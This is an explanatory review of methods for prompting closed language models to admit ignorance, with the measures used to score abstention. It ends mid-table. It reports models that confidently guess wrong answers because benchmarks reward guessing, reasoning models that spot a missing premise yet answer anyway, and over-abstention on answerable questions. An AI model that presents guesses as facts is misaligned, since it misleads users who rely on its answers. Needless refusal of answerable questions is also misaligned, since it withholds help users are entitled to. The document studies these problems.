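# Searching for prompts that make closed language models admit ignorance: methods, differences between models, and limits

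## What is appropriate refusal, and what can an outsider change in a closed model?

When someone asks a large language model for a fact, it usually gives an answer, whether or not its training data contained the fact. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond with a day and month "if you know". In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

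Each of those dates is a hallucination: a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. The prompt had invited abstention, which means declining to answer because the model does not know or because the question has no answer. "I don't know" is the plainest form. (To say that a model knows something means only that it gives the right answer reliably when someone asks.)

Abstention can look like a chatbot's refusal to help with a burglary, but the reasons differ. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines safety refusal as declining a harmful request for safety reasons, even where the model could comply. It defines abstention as declining to answer when the model lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues, counts both as abstention.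 The narrower sense fits the birthday case better, because refusing harmful requests more often does not make a model better at recognising what it does not know.

An appropriate refusal is an abstention on a question that the model would have answered wrongly or that has no correct answer. Over-abstention is abstention on a question that the model would have answered correctly. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate, but it would be useless.

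Both definitions are awkward to measure because they depend on the reply the model would have given if it hadn't refused. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) measures over-abstention more simply, as the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains. By that measure, "I don't know" would have counted as over-abstention in DeepSeek-V3's case, because the question about Kalai's birthday has an answer.

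Hedged replies are also hard to classify as answers or abstentions. Wen and colleagues treat "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) includes a grading prompt that counts a reply as an answer if it lacks sufficient caveats, so a well-hedged guess can pass for an abstention even if it gives the reader a wrong date.

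### Reasons to abstain

In the birthday case, the model lacks a fact that many people know. Whether it should abstain depends on the model as much as on the question, since another model may have the date. *I-CALM* (2026), which tries to improve abstention through the prompt alone, stresses that much earlier work tests questions on which abstaining is always correct, whereas questions that expose a gap in a model's knowledge have checkable answers. Some gaps are predictable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 30 April 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff, so without a web search the model lacks the result of an election held that June.

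Other questions have no answer because they rest on a false premise or ask about something invented. Itai and colleagues built pairs of test questions by swapping a single name. For example, they replaced the title in "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" with *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. They classify the invented novel as missing knowledge, which is understandable because a model has little basis for distinguishing a nonexistent novel from one absent from its training data. "I don't know" is a safe reply in both cases, but "there is no such novel" is correct only when the novel does not exist. Questions that nobody can settle also belong in this group. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) describes the SelfAware test set, which consists of speculative questions, subjective questions, and questions without scientific consensus.

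In other cases, a user asks the model to answer from a text that does not contain the answer. SQuAD 2.0, a widely used set of reading questions, tests this with unanswerable questions written to look answerable. An added instruction probably has the best chance of working here, because the model can be told to check the text in the prompt, whereas it has no text to check when asked for a birthday it does not know.

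Ambiguous questions are a slightly different case, because the most useful reply is often a clarifying question. Itai and colleagues give the example of asking for the release date of *Casino Royale*, a title shared by more than one film.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace guessing to both stages of training. In pretraining, a developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts a huge body of text well. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant.

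Their argument about pretraining compares producing true statements with recognising them. Take a mixture, half of it valid statements from the training text and half random errors, and ask for a sorting into valid and invalid. Any language model can do the sorting: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The paper then proves that

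err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of the mixture that it sorts wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the share of the training text those statements make up.

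The factor of two arises because an error above the cut-off adds 1/(2|E|) to the sorting mistakes, but the model produces it with probability greater than 1/|E|, at least twice as much. Below the cut-off, the sorting mistakes are valid statements to which the model gives too little probability. A calibrated model must still give all statements below the cut-off, valid or not, about as much combined probability as the training text does. The valid ones can hold at most |V|/|E| of the model's total probability, so errors take up the rest of that combined probability.

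For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because every right date has 364 wrong ones, and the standard pretraining objective tends to keep δ small. The bound on errors therefore depends mainly on how well the model can sort right answers from wrong ones. This is easy for spelling, which follows patterns, so misspellings are rare. Because birthdays follow no pattern, sorting dates that the training text never mentions is close to chance, so err_iiv approaches one half and the bound approaches one.

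A related result is that, for arbitrary facts, the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make up national capitals, which appear many times. The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's method of using the things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen.

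The bound does not explain all hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, an updated version of the argument in *Nature*, note that invented references are a notorious kind of hallucination, even though books and articles are usually mentioned many times. They suggest that neural networks store titles less well than databases do.

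Post-training should remove such errors, and does remove many. According to the second half of the argument, some remain because most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A model that guesses a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while abstaining always scores zero, so guessing has the higher expected score however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but an abstention could still score below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

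For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and the results clearly show the effect on rankings.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

On accuracy alone o4-mini comes out ahead, with more than three times as many wrong answers.

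The first half of the case has stronger support than the second. It is a theorem that assumes error-free training text, which is a conservative assumption because real text contains mistakes that models can pick up. In the second half, the finding that the tests reward guessing supports an inference that developers, who choose data and methods with those tests in mind, end up with models that guess. This inference is plausible, but neither paper trains the same model under both kinds of scoring to measure how much the guessing changes.

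Sources also disagree about whether hallucination is avoidable at all. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees about the incentives but holds that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee some baseline rate, whatever the scoring. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) replies to such claims that a model can always abstain. The paper behind that post gives the trivial example of a program that answers from a fixed database and a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". Much of the disagreement is about how much the model is expected to answer. The database program never errs because it attempts so little, but a general assistant has to decide for each question whether it knows enough. A larger model does not necessarily find this easier. OpenAI points out that a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows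 some has to judge how far to trust what it knows.

### What an outsider can see and set

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, so outsiders can only send it text and read its replies. Black-box methods need only this access. DeepSeek-V3's weights are public, but Kalai and colleagues used the model through its app, which gave them no more access than users of a closed model have.

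A language model first splits a question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "DEEPSEEK" becomes D/EEP/SEE/K, which may be part of why DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in the word. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model's weights turn them into new lists of numbers, called activations. Qwen3-4B, a small model with public weights, has 36 layers, each producing 2,560 numbers per token. Itai and colleagues found a pattern in those numbers that separates questions about real things from questions about invented ones, and they made the model abstain more or less by adding or subtracting that pattern. Only the developer of a closed model can look for such a pattern in it.

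The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a procedure called sampling picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are picked, and two others, top_p and top_k, exclude the unlikely ones. The probabilities would be useful for detecting guesses. If a model is asked for someone's birthday and spreads the probability over all twelve months, its answer is probably a guess. But the probabilities are an imperfect guide. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but matched it less closely after post-training.

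A request to a closed model has few fields. Microsoft's sample request to GPT-5 contains a standing instruction, or system prompt ("You are a helpful assistant."), the user's question, a limit on reply length and a level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI labels the system prompt a "developer" message, and anyone who builds on the model can write it.

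Users now have fewer of the other controls. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to omit the temperature, top_p and top_k settings. Fable 5.2 also rejects prefilling, in which the user writes the opening words of the reply for the model to continue. Users can choose among five levels of effort but cannot turn reasoning off, and OpenAI's *Model guidance* describes the same arrangement for GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's interface has let users of some models request the probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. EvoLink, a company that resells access, lists those probabilities, temperature and top_p among the features removed for GPT-6 Astra.

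A closed model returns mostly just its reply. The reasoning before it may stay hidden. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that the interface for Claude Opus 5 omits the reasoning by default and supplies a summary on request. Some safety refusals are easy to spot, because Claude Fable 5.2 runs separate safety classifiers and the interface returns a specific code when they decline a request. An "I don't know" is ordinary text, so a person or another model has to read the reply to find it. An outsider can also ask the same question several times. Contradictory answers, like the three birthdays, suggest that the model has no stable belief behind them, as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* observes.

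Only the developer can read or alter a closed model's activations, edit its weights directly, or decide what post-training rewards. Of the controls left to an outsider, the wording of the prompt is the least restricted. When Anthropic removed the sampling settings from a Claude model in April 2026, its advice was to "use prompting to guide the model's behavior" (quoted in AI Beat, 2026). However, wording that works can stop working without notice. A line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually kept Claude Fable 5.1 from reasoning before it answered, but in Anthropic's own tests it failed to stop Fable 5.2 from doing so at medium effort or above.

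A prompt addition is text that a user adds to the system prompt or the question to change how a model behaves. It can greatly change how often the model abstains. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess on every SimpleQA question, the share it left unanswered fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Correct answers rose by about 6 percentage points and wrong ones by about 56, so the model had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong. Following that instruction took no judgement about which questions to guess on. The "if you know" in the birthday prompt required the model to abstain only on questions it couldn't answer, which is harder, and DeepSeek-V3 still invented three dates. How far can added text alone improve a closed model's choice of which questions to decline?

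## How can better refusal be told apart from more caution?

When a prompt addition makes a model abstain more often and its remaining answers are more reliable, the model may have become better at identifying the questions it would get wrong. Alternatively, it may rank the questions exactly as before but require more certainty before answering. This changes only its operating point, so it avoids some errors but also withholds some right answers. An ordinary test cannot distinguish these explanations because it does not record how the model would have answered the questions it declined.

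A forced-answer pass fills that gap. The tester first lets the model answer or abstain, then makes it give a best guess on every question it declined, and grades the guesses along with the answers. *I-CALM* builds five measures on the resulting counts:

- Coverage is the share of all questions that the model answers.
- The false-answer rate is the share of wrong answers among the answers it gives.
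- The error capture rate is the share it declines of the questions it would get wrong.
- Correct-answer retention is the share it answers of the questions it would get right.
- J = error capture rate + correct-answer retention − 1.

W. J. Youden proposed J in 1950 for rating medical diagnostic tests. Here the "disease" is a wrong answer, and an abstention is a positive test result. J also equals the abstention rate on questions the model would get wrong minus the abstention rate on questions it would get right. J is 1 when the model abstains on exactly the questions it would get wrong. It is about 0 when the model abstains at random, whatever the rate, and when it always or never abstains.

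### Three prompts on the same questions

In this invented example, a model would get 500 of 1,000 questions right and 500 wrong if it had to answer them all. Under prompt A, it abstains on 250 of the questions it would get wrong and 50 of those it would get right. Under the stricter prompt B, it abstains on 450 of the questions it would get wrong and 250 of those it would get right. Under prompt C, it abstains on 700 questions at random, 350 of each kind.

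| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| False-answer rate | 36% | 17% | 50% |
| Error capture rate | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Correct-answer retention | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| J | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

B stops 200 more wrong answers than A but also gives up 200 more right ones, so its additional abstentions fall on questions the model had an even chance of answering correctly. J is the same for both, although B looks twice as good by false-answer rate alone.

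If the model abstained at random, its false-answer rate would stay at 50%, the same as if it answered every question. The lower rates for A and B therefore show that the model abstains more often on questions it would get wrong than on ones it would get right. They do not show that B made the model better at telling them apart, because any model that can do so even roughly can lower its false-answer rate by answering less.

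One way to avoid the problem is to compare prompts at equal coverage. B and C both leave 300 questions answered, but 50 of B's answers are wrong, compared with 150 of C's. Real prompts seldom have the same coverage, but a tester can match it. *I-CALM* does this using verbal confidence. It asks the model to state a probability for each answer, ranks the answers by that probability, and keeps the most confident ones until coverage equals that of the prompt under test.

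### The Refusal Index

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Refusal Index, a measure of targeting that should not depend on the operating point. For each question, there is some chance that the model will refuse, and some chance that it will be wrong if it has to answer. The index is Spearman's rank correlation between these two chances across the test set. It is 1 if both chances rank the questions in the same order, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Because only the order matters, a prompt that makes refusal more likely on every question without reordering them leaves the index unchanged.

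Measuring those chances directly takes many runs, so Pan and colleagues estimate the correlation from an ordinary run and a forced-answer pass. They assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for how strongly it prompts a refusal and one for its difficulty, and that the pair follows a two-dimensional normal distribution with correlation ρ. The model declines when the refusal score passes a cut-off τ_R and errs when the difficulty score passes a cut-off τ_W. The observed refusal rate r and the error rate μ under forced answering fix both:

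τ_R = Φ⁻¹(1 − r),  τ_W = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

Φ⁻¹ turns a share of a normal distribution into the score below which that share lies. For any value of ρ, the model now predicts how many questions the tester should find in each of four groups: answered right, answered wrong, declined with a right guess, and declined with a wrong guess. The estimate is the ρ that makes the observed counts most likely, and a standard formula converts it into a rank correlation:

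Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

Statisticians call this construction a Gaussian copula. It describes how the ranks of two quantities are related without specifying the distribution of either quantity.

In the invented example, prompt A gives ρ ≈ 0.68 and a Refusal Index of about 0.66. Prompt B gives exactly the same values, because the counts for questions still answered under B (250 right, 50 wrong) are the reverse of those for questions declined under A (50 right, 250 wrong). Prompt C gives 0.

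The copula also lets us show the difference between operating point and targeting on a graph of the share of questions answered correctly against the refusal rate. The curve starts at the model's accuracy under forced answering, where it refuses nothing, and ends at zero, where it refuses everything. Pan and colleagues prove that a higher ρ gives a higher curve everywhere between these endpoints. The operating point is a position along one curve, while better targeting gives a higher curve. A and B lie on the same curve, so they differ only in operating point.

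J changes along such a curve, even though the model sorts the questions equally well at every point. A prompt on the same curve as A and B that made the model decline half the questions would prevent about 368 wrong answers and lose 132 right ones, for a J of 0.47. One that made it decline only 5% would prevent 48 wrong answers and lose 2 right ones, for a J of 0.09. J tends to be highest near the middle of the curve, so someone who searches for the prompt with the best J may find one that only moves the model there.

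This complicates the results of one trial in *I-CALM*. Removing the request for verbal confidence from the prompt improved GPT-5 mini's false-answer rate from 36% to 26%, but reduced coverage from 56% to 25% and J from 0.44 to 0.30. *I-CALM* concludes that the model was withholding answers indiscriminately. If the copula fits this case, however, the lower coverage would have caused about half of the fall in J even if targeting had not changed. The rest does point to worse targeting.

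Pan and colleagues compared the copula with three alternatives across 16 models and four prompts and found that it had the best average fit. This gives the copula only limited support, because once the refusal rate and the error rate are fixed, only one of the four counts is free to vary, so a single ρ can reproduce any one table exactly. A better check is whether the Refusal Index holds steady as prompts raise and lower the refusal rate, and it moved much less than the older scores did. They also asked each question 100 times and measured how well the frequency of refusal predicted errors. Across models, the results had a correlation of 0.85 with the index.

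The index needs a fair number of refusals and a large test. It takes an estimated 25% more questions, or thereabouts, to be as stable as simpler scores. For Gemma-3-12B, a small open model that declined only 16% of the SimpleQA questions, the reported index is 0.25, which lies outside its reported 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.19.

### The price of a wrong answer

Whether A or B is the better prompt to use depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Neither J nor the Refusal Index settles that choice. If a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns none, and a wrong answer loses k points, then a model whose chance of being right is p earns p − k(1 − p) points on average by answering. It should therefore answer only if p exceeds k/(1 + k), which is 50% when k is 1 and 75% when k is 3.

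Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, uses this scoring, starting from a threshold t and setting the penalty for a wrong answer to t/(1 − t). Kalai and colleagues suggest an equivalent version for prompts, in which a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t.

The table applies three penalties to the invented example. Its last column gives a further measure, the hallucination rate of the AA-Omniscience test.

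| | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | AA-Omniscience hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 450 | 200 | −300 | 45% |
| Prompt B | 250 | 200 | 100 | 7% |
| Prompt C (random) | 150 | 0 | −300 | 18% |
| Answer everything | 500 | 0 | −1,000 | 100% |
| Abstain on everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

With no penalty for wrong answers, answering every question scores highest, so ordinary accuracy tests reward guessing. A and B tie at a penalty of 1. At a penalty of 3, B is clearly ahead, and A scores lower than answering nothing. A also scores no better than C, which abstains at random, and would score worse than C at any heavier penalty, even though A is more likely to abstain on questions it would get wrong and C is not. This score is the right one for choosing a prompt when the user knows how much harm an error does, but it is a poor measure of whether the model has become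 better at telling what it knows.

AA-Omniscience comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it, the test asks hard factual questions without web access and tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. A second model grades each reply as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). Two formulas follow:

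index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index is the score with a penalty of 1, rescaled to run from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition, calls it the Net Score. In the example, A and B both get 20 and C gets 0. A model that declined every question would also get 0. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A score of 0 would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested, though none of those models declined more than 58% of the questions.

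The hallucination rate is easy to confuse with the false-answer rate. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all replies that were not correct, including abstentions. It would equal one minus the error capture rate if the model never declined a question it could answer and gave no partial answers. But the test has no forced-answer pass, so its results don't show which abstentions were appropriate. Each right answer that a model withholds adds an abstention to the denominator and lowers the rate, which is why random refusal, at 18%, scores better than prompt A, at 45%. A prompt that made the model decline 250 questions it would get right, and none it would get wrong, would lower the rate from 100% to 67%, even though its J would be −0.5.

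A low hallucination rate therefore means little without the accuracy. In its overall ranking of models, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Of those 15 points, A and B would each score about 7.2, C would score 5.6, and answering everything or declining everything would each score 5. The two numbers together rank the three prompts sensibly, which the hallucination rate alone does not.

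### Getting the forced answers

*I-CALM* collects the forced guess in the same reply by requiring a model that writes "I don't know" to add its best guess. This takes one request per question, but the prompt already includes that requirement when the model decides whether to abstain. The model may therefore abstain more freely than in ordinary use, where "I don't know" ends the reply.

Pan and colleagues use a separate run for only the questions the model declined. The second prompt tells the model always to answer and includes ten worked examples that all end in an answer. If the model still declines, they grade the reply as incorrect. This can inflate the score of a model that keeps declining. Suppose that under prompt A the model declined again on the 50 declined questions it could have got right. The tester would then count 550 would-be errors, 300 of them caught, and 450 right answers,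 all of them retained. J would rise from 0.40 to 0.55, even though the model could answer the same questions as before.

Another weakness of a separate run is that the model's answer may differ between runs. Pan and colleagues found that, for any two of their prompts, the answers were both right or both wrong on more than 90% of the questions answered under both. That is reassuring for a broad comparison of models, but disagreement on even a few per cent of questions could hide or mimic the effect of a small change in wording.

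Moon studied 12 versions of small open models and found that, at equal coverage, they withheld more right answers than a rule based on their own estimates of correctness would have. The excess averaged 6.8% of abstentions, but two checks for changing answers gave 1.3% and 14.8%.

Someone comparing several prompts can reduce the problem by running the forced-answer pass once, on every question, and scoring all the prompts against those answers. This requires a full extra run, but it prevents one prompt from looking better just because its forced guesses came out differently. The invented example assumes this method, and Moon uses it for several of the comparisons.

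Chance also affects the scores. The 95% margin on prompt A's J is about ±0.05 with 1,000 questions and about ±0.16 with 100, and the latter is probably larger than most differences between two sensible instructions. Those margins cover only the choice of questions, but refusals also vary from run to run. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) reports a similar problem in training small models, where two trainings that differed only in their random seed could disagree about what to refuse as much as a trained model disagreed with the original. The paper therefore reports a loss of refusals only as the excess over this background level. Someone testing prompts can do the same, using as the background level the number of decisions that change when one prompt is run twice.

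### Errors in grading

All these measures depend on a grader judging whether each reply is right, wrong or an abstention. Random grading mistakes mostly make the result less clear. If a grader swapped the right and wrong labels on a random 5% of the answers and guesses in the example, whether or not the model had abstained, J for prompts A and B would fall from 0.40 to 0.36. Faulty answer keys have a similar effect, because a model that confidently gives the true answer is then counted as failing to catch its own error. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis revised questions that were ambiguous or contained errors.

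Systematic mistakes do more harm, especially mistakes about what counts as an abstention. Moon checked three graders against labels for 240 randomly chosen replies. One language model agreed with the labels on 97.1% of them and a second on 95.4%. A simple program that matched answers against a list and looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence agreed on 83.8%. More than a third of the replies that the main grader counted as abstentions did not say so in the first sentence. The program found almost no abstentions in three of the four model families. In the four model versions where it found enough abstentions to repeat the comparison with the models' own estimates, it tripled the apparent excess of withheld right answers, from 0.097 to 0.296. Phrase matching is attractive for a large search because it costs nothing, but it would favour prompts that make the model use the expected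 words.

Replies that both abstain and guess can be common. Lim and colleagues graded abstentions and attempted answers separately. When they pushed the activations of the open model Qwen 3.5 towards abstention, it abstained in 88% of its replies, but 60% of all replies both abstained and attempted an answer. The abstention rate is therefore 88% if these mixed replies count as abstentions and 28% if they don't.

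Published grading instructions differ on how to score a hedged guess. Jackson and colleagues include an example reply with a statement of ignorance about who devised a thought experiment, followed by two names, one of them correct. Their instructions grade it as not attempted. The instructions that Pan and colleagues use mark an answer as incorrect if it contradicts the reference, even if it is hedged. A prompt that only made a model write "I'm not sure, but" before each guess could therefore look like a large improvement under one set of instructions and no improvement under the other. It seems safest to count a hedged guess as an answer, or at least to report such replies separately.

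Safety refusals also need separate treatment, because a grader that only checks whether the model attempted an answer will count a refusal to answer a question about poisons as an admission of ignorance. Pan and colleagues warn that their index may not apply to safety refusals.

### Questions that have no answer

The forced-answer pass doesn't work for a question such as who wrote the nonexistent novel *Starlight Reverie*. Any name the model gives is wrong, so it has no correct answer to withhold. If a test contains only such questions, correct-answer retention has a denominator of zero, J is undefined, and a prompt that makes the model say "I don't know" to everything gets a perfect score.

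Pan and colleagues had this problem with two sets of questions about supplied texts, one where the text lacked the evidence for an answer and one where several texts contradicted one another. The researchers mixed each set with an equal number of answerable factual questions, which makes the correlation computable. However, the answerable questions came without a text, so a model could appear to have excellent targeting by abstaining whenever it was given a text, without judging whether the question was answerable.

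Matched question pairs avoid this. Itai and colleagues, whose test pairs the invented novel with *Pride and Prejudice*, report the abstention rate on questions that call for it alongside the over-abstention rate on answerable ones. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives a measure close to J. A model that says "I don't know" to everything gets 100% on both, so its difference is zero. Since the paired questions differ only in a name, their form doesn't reveal which one is answerable.

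The answerable twins still need their own forced-answer pass, because the plain over-abstention rate also counts appropriate abstentions as faults. A tester can use the forced guesses to identify the real novels the model could have attributed correctly, and count only abstentions on those novels as faults.

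## Which instructions make a model abstain?

Hand-written prompt additions mostly use six elements: permission to say "I don't know", a list of situations that call for abstention, a minimum confidence for answering, points for right and wrong answers, a request that the model state its confidence, and principles of honesty. Some leave more to the model than others, since a list describes which questions to decline, while bare permission lets the model decide what counts as not knowing.

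### Permission to say "I don't know"

The shortest additions are a single sentence. *I-CALM* tests one that tells the model to first say "I don't know" if it truly doesn't know. Anthropic's guide *Reduce hallucinations* similarly advises giving Claude explicit permission to admit uncertainty. For long documents, the guide also suggests having Claude copy out the relevant passages word for word before it answers, so that it can check its answer against them.

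Permission to abstain probably helps because a quiz question implies that an answer is required, and the added sentence makes abstaining acceptable. The sentence sets no threshold for how unsure a model should be before it abstains, so each model uses its own. With the sentence in *I-CALM*, one model answered 70% of the questions and another answered almost none.

Some prompt writers make the clause sterner. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan et al., 2024) tested strict wording on multiple-choice questions, some of which had no correct option. The wording sometimes helped, but even GPT-4, one of the strongest models of the time, had trouble abstaining. A sterner clause calls for more abstention without indicating which questions to decline, so its main effect is probably to move the operating point.

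### Lists of situations

A longer addition describes the kinds of question to decline. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested a system prompt of this type, under which the model should reply "I don't know" when there is too little evidence for a definite answer. If a question is "nonsensical, underspecified or makes incorrect assumptions", the model should ask for clarification rather than guess what the user meant. The prompt also includes a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 and a note that the model has no internet access, which should help it recognise questions about later events.

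Along with answerable questions, the test's 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 on which a model should abstain. Some of these are about things nobody knows yet, such as the host of the 2050 Olympics. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or are about events after the model's training. The researchers made more by deleting the background from maths and science problems, which left fragments such as "How many bolts in total does it take?" Without the special prompt, the best of 20 models, Qwen2.5 32B, abstained on 71% of the questions where it should have, averaged over the datasets. GPT-4o abstained on 69%.

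With the prompt, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained on more of these questions, and precision, the share of abstentions that were warranted, fell only slightly. The paper plots the gains but gives no numbers for them.

Part of the improvement may come from the prompt telling the model to ask for clarification, which the grading instructions count as an abstention. A user would still welcome the change. The grader is a weaker point, since it is a small Llama model that agreed with human labels on 88% of replies. Its instructions also included the label for whether the question called for abstention, which could bias it in close cases.

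A list like this helps a model detect faults that are visible in the question, such as a missing number in a maths problem, but it doesn't help the model identify which birthdays it can recall correctly.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that reasoning training, which rewards a model for working through a problem at length and reaching a correct final answer, made abstention worse. They compared two open reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and abstention on questions that called for it was 24 percentage points lower on average. DeepSeek R1 Distill abstained on 46% of these questions, compared with 66% for Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 abstained on 43%, compared with 71% for Qwen2.5 32B. OpenAI's o1, a closed reasoning model, abstained on 66%, so a reasoning model can do about as well as most ordinary ones. All these models date from early 2025 or before.

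The reasoning models often identified the problem in their reasoning but answered anyway. One question asked how fast the top of a sliding ladder was falling but omitted the ladder's length. s1.1 mentioned the omission repeatedly in its reasoning and tried several lengths, then picked one of the four options. It treated the question about bolts as being about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000. The system prompt may have helped reasoning models too because they often only had to report a gap they had already identified.

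### Confidence targets

A confidence target tells the model how sure it must be to answer, which permission to abstain leaves open. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated level, such as 75%, and adding a scoring rule under which following that instruction gives the highest expected score.

The penalty for a wrong answer follows from the target. When a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses k points, the break-even point is a confidence of k/(1 + k). To place it at the target t, set k/(1 + k) equal to t and solve for k:

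k = t/(1 − t)

A target of 90% therefore needs a penalty of 9. At 99% the penalty is 99, because one error has to cancel out 99 right answers.

Points for abstaining move the break-even point as well. If a right answer earns a, a wrong answer loses b and an abstention earns g, a model with probability p of being right should answer when pa − (1 − p)b > g, which means

p > (b + g)/(a + b)

Someone who wants a threshold of 70% can therefore deduct 2⅓ points for an error and give nothing for abstaining, or deduct 1 point for an error and give 0.4 points for abstaining. A model that maximized its expected score would behave the same way under both rules.

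To follow either rule, a model has to estimate its chance of being right and then act on the estimate. If the prompt gives only the points and no target in words, the model also has to calculate the threshold.

### A combined prompt, taken apart

*I-CALM* uses the second of those rules without mentioning the 70% threshold. Its system prompt lists five principles, labelled a constitution: tell the truth, treat topics with respect and humility, make no assumptions without evidence, take responsibility for your words, and honour reason and clarity. The user's message then sets the scores at +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". The model is also asked for a confidence between 0 and 1 and told again that it may say "I don't know".

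The researchers tested it mainly on PopQA, a set of 14,267 short factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. They asked GPT-5 mini each question once, at its lowest reasoning effort. (The appendix lists GPT-5.5's identifier beside the name GPT-5 mini, which looks like a mistake.) Then they removed one ingredient at a time.

| Prompt | Coverage | False-answer rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
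| Full *I-CALM* prompt | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Without verbal confidence | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |
| Without norms | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |

Payoffs and norms both made GPT-5 mini abstain more, but asking for verbal confidence more than doubled the number of questions it answered. One likely reason is that the model could express doubt by giving a shaky answer a low score, such as 0.3, instead of abstaining. Consistent with this explanation, GPT-5 mini gave many wrong answers with low or middling confidence when the prompt offered no reward for abstaining. Such answers do little harm if the user sees the score, but an application that shows only the answer would present them as facts.

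The exact form of the request seems to matter little. *I-CALM* reports testing GPT-4o mini with several paraphrases and with scales that went up to 1, 20 or 100. The share of wrong answers when the model had to answer was 62% or 63% in every case. The scores also correlated moderately (0.5 to 0.6) with the probabilities the model assigned to its words.

The full prompt has the highest J, but J also changes with the operating point, so the table alone does not show that every ingredient improved targeting. At equal coverage, GPT-5 mini did slightly better when the researchers asked only for verbal confidence and kept the most confident answers.

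The norms are the most surprising part of the prompt, because they contain no rule about when to abstain. Each of the five, tested on its own with the payoffs and the confidence request in place, lowered the false-answer rate from 42% to between 36% and 40%. "Treat all topics with respect and humility" worked as well as the instruction to tell the truth.

The most effective single norm was "Do not make assumptions without evidence", but used alone it also raised the error rate under forced answering from 55.5% to 61.4%. The model's fallback guesses became worse, perhaps because the instruction discouraged guessing altogether. This inflates the abstention measures, since a question the model could have answered now counts as one it would have got wrong.

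*I-CALM* takes the differences between norms as evidence that their content matters, not just the addition of more instructions. The experiment did not test this directly by comparing the norms with five irrelevant sentences of similar length. Without that comparison, the safest reading is that a short passage about honesty made this model more cautious, for unclear reasons.

### How much the points matter

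The break-even formula lets us compare what GPT-5 mini did under different payoffs with what would have earned it the most points. All the prompts in the table ask for verbal confidence and leave out the norms. Where a prompt does not mention points for abstaining, the calculation uses zero.

| Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | not mentioned | 0% | 88% |
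| +1 | −1 | not mentioned | 50% | 85% |
| +1 | −1 | +0.2 | 60% | 69% |
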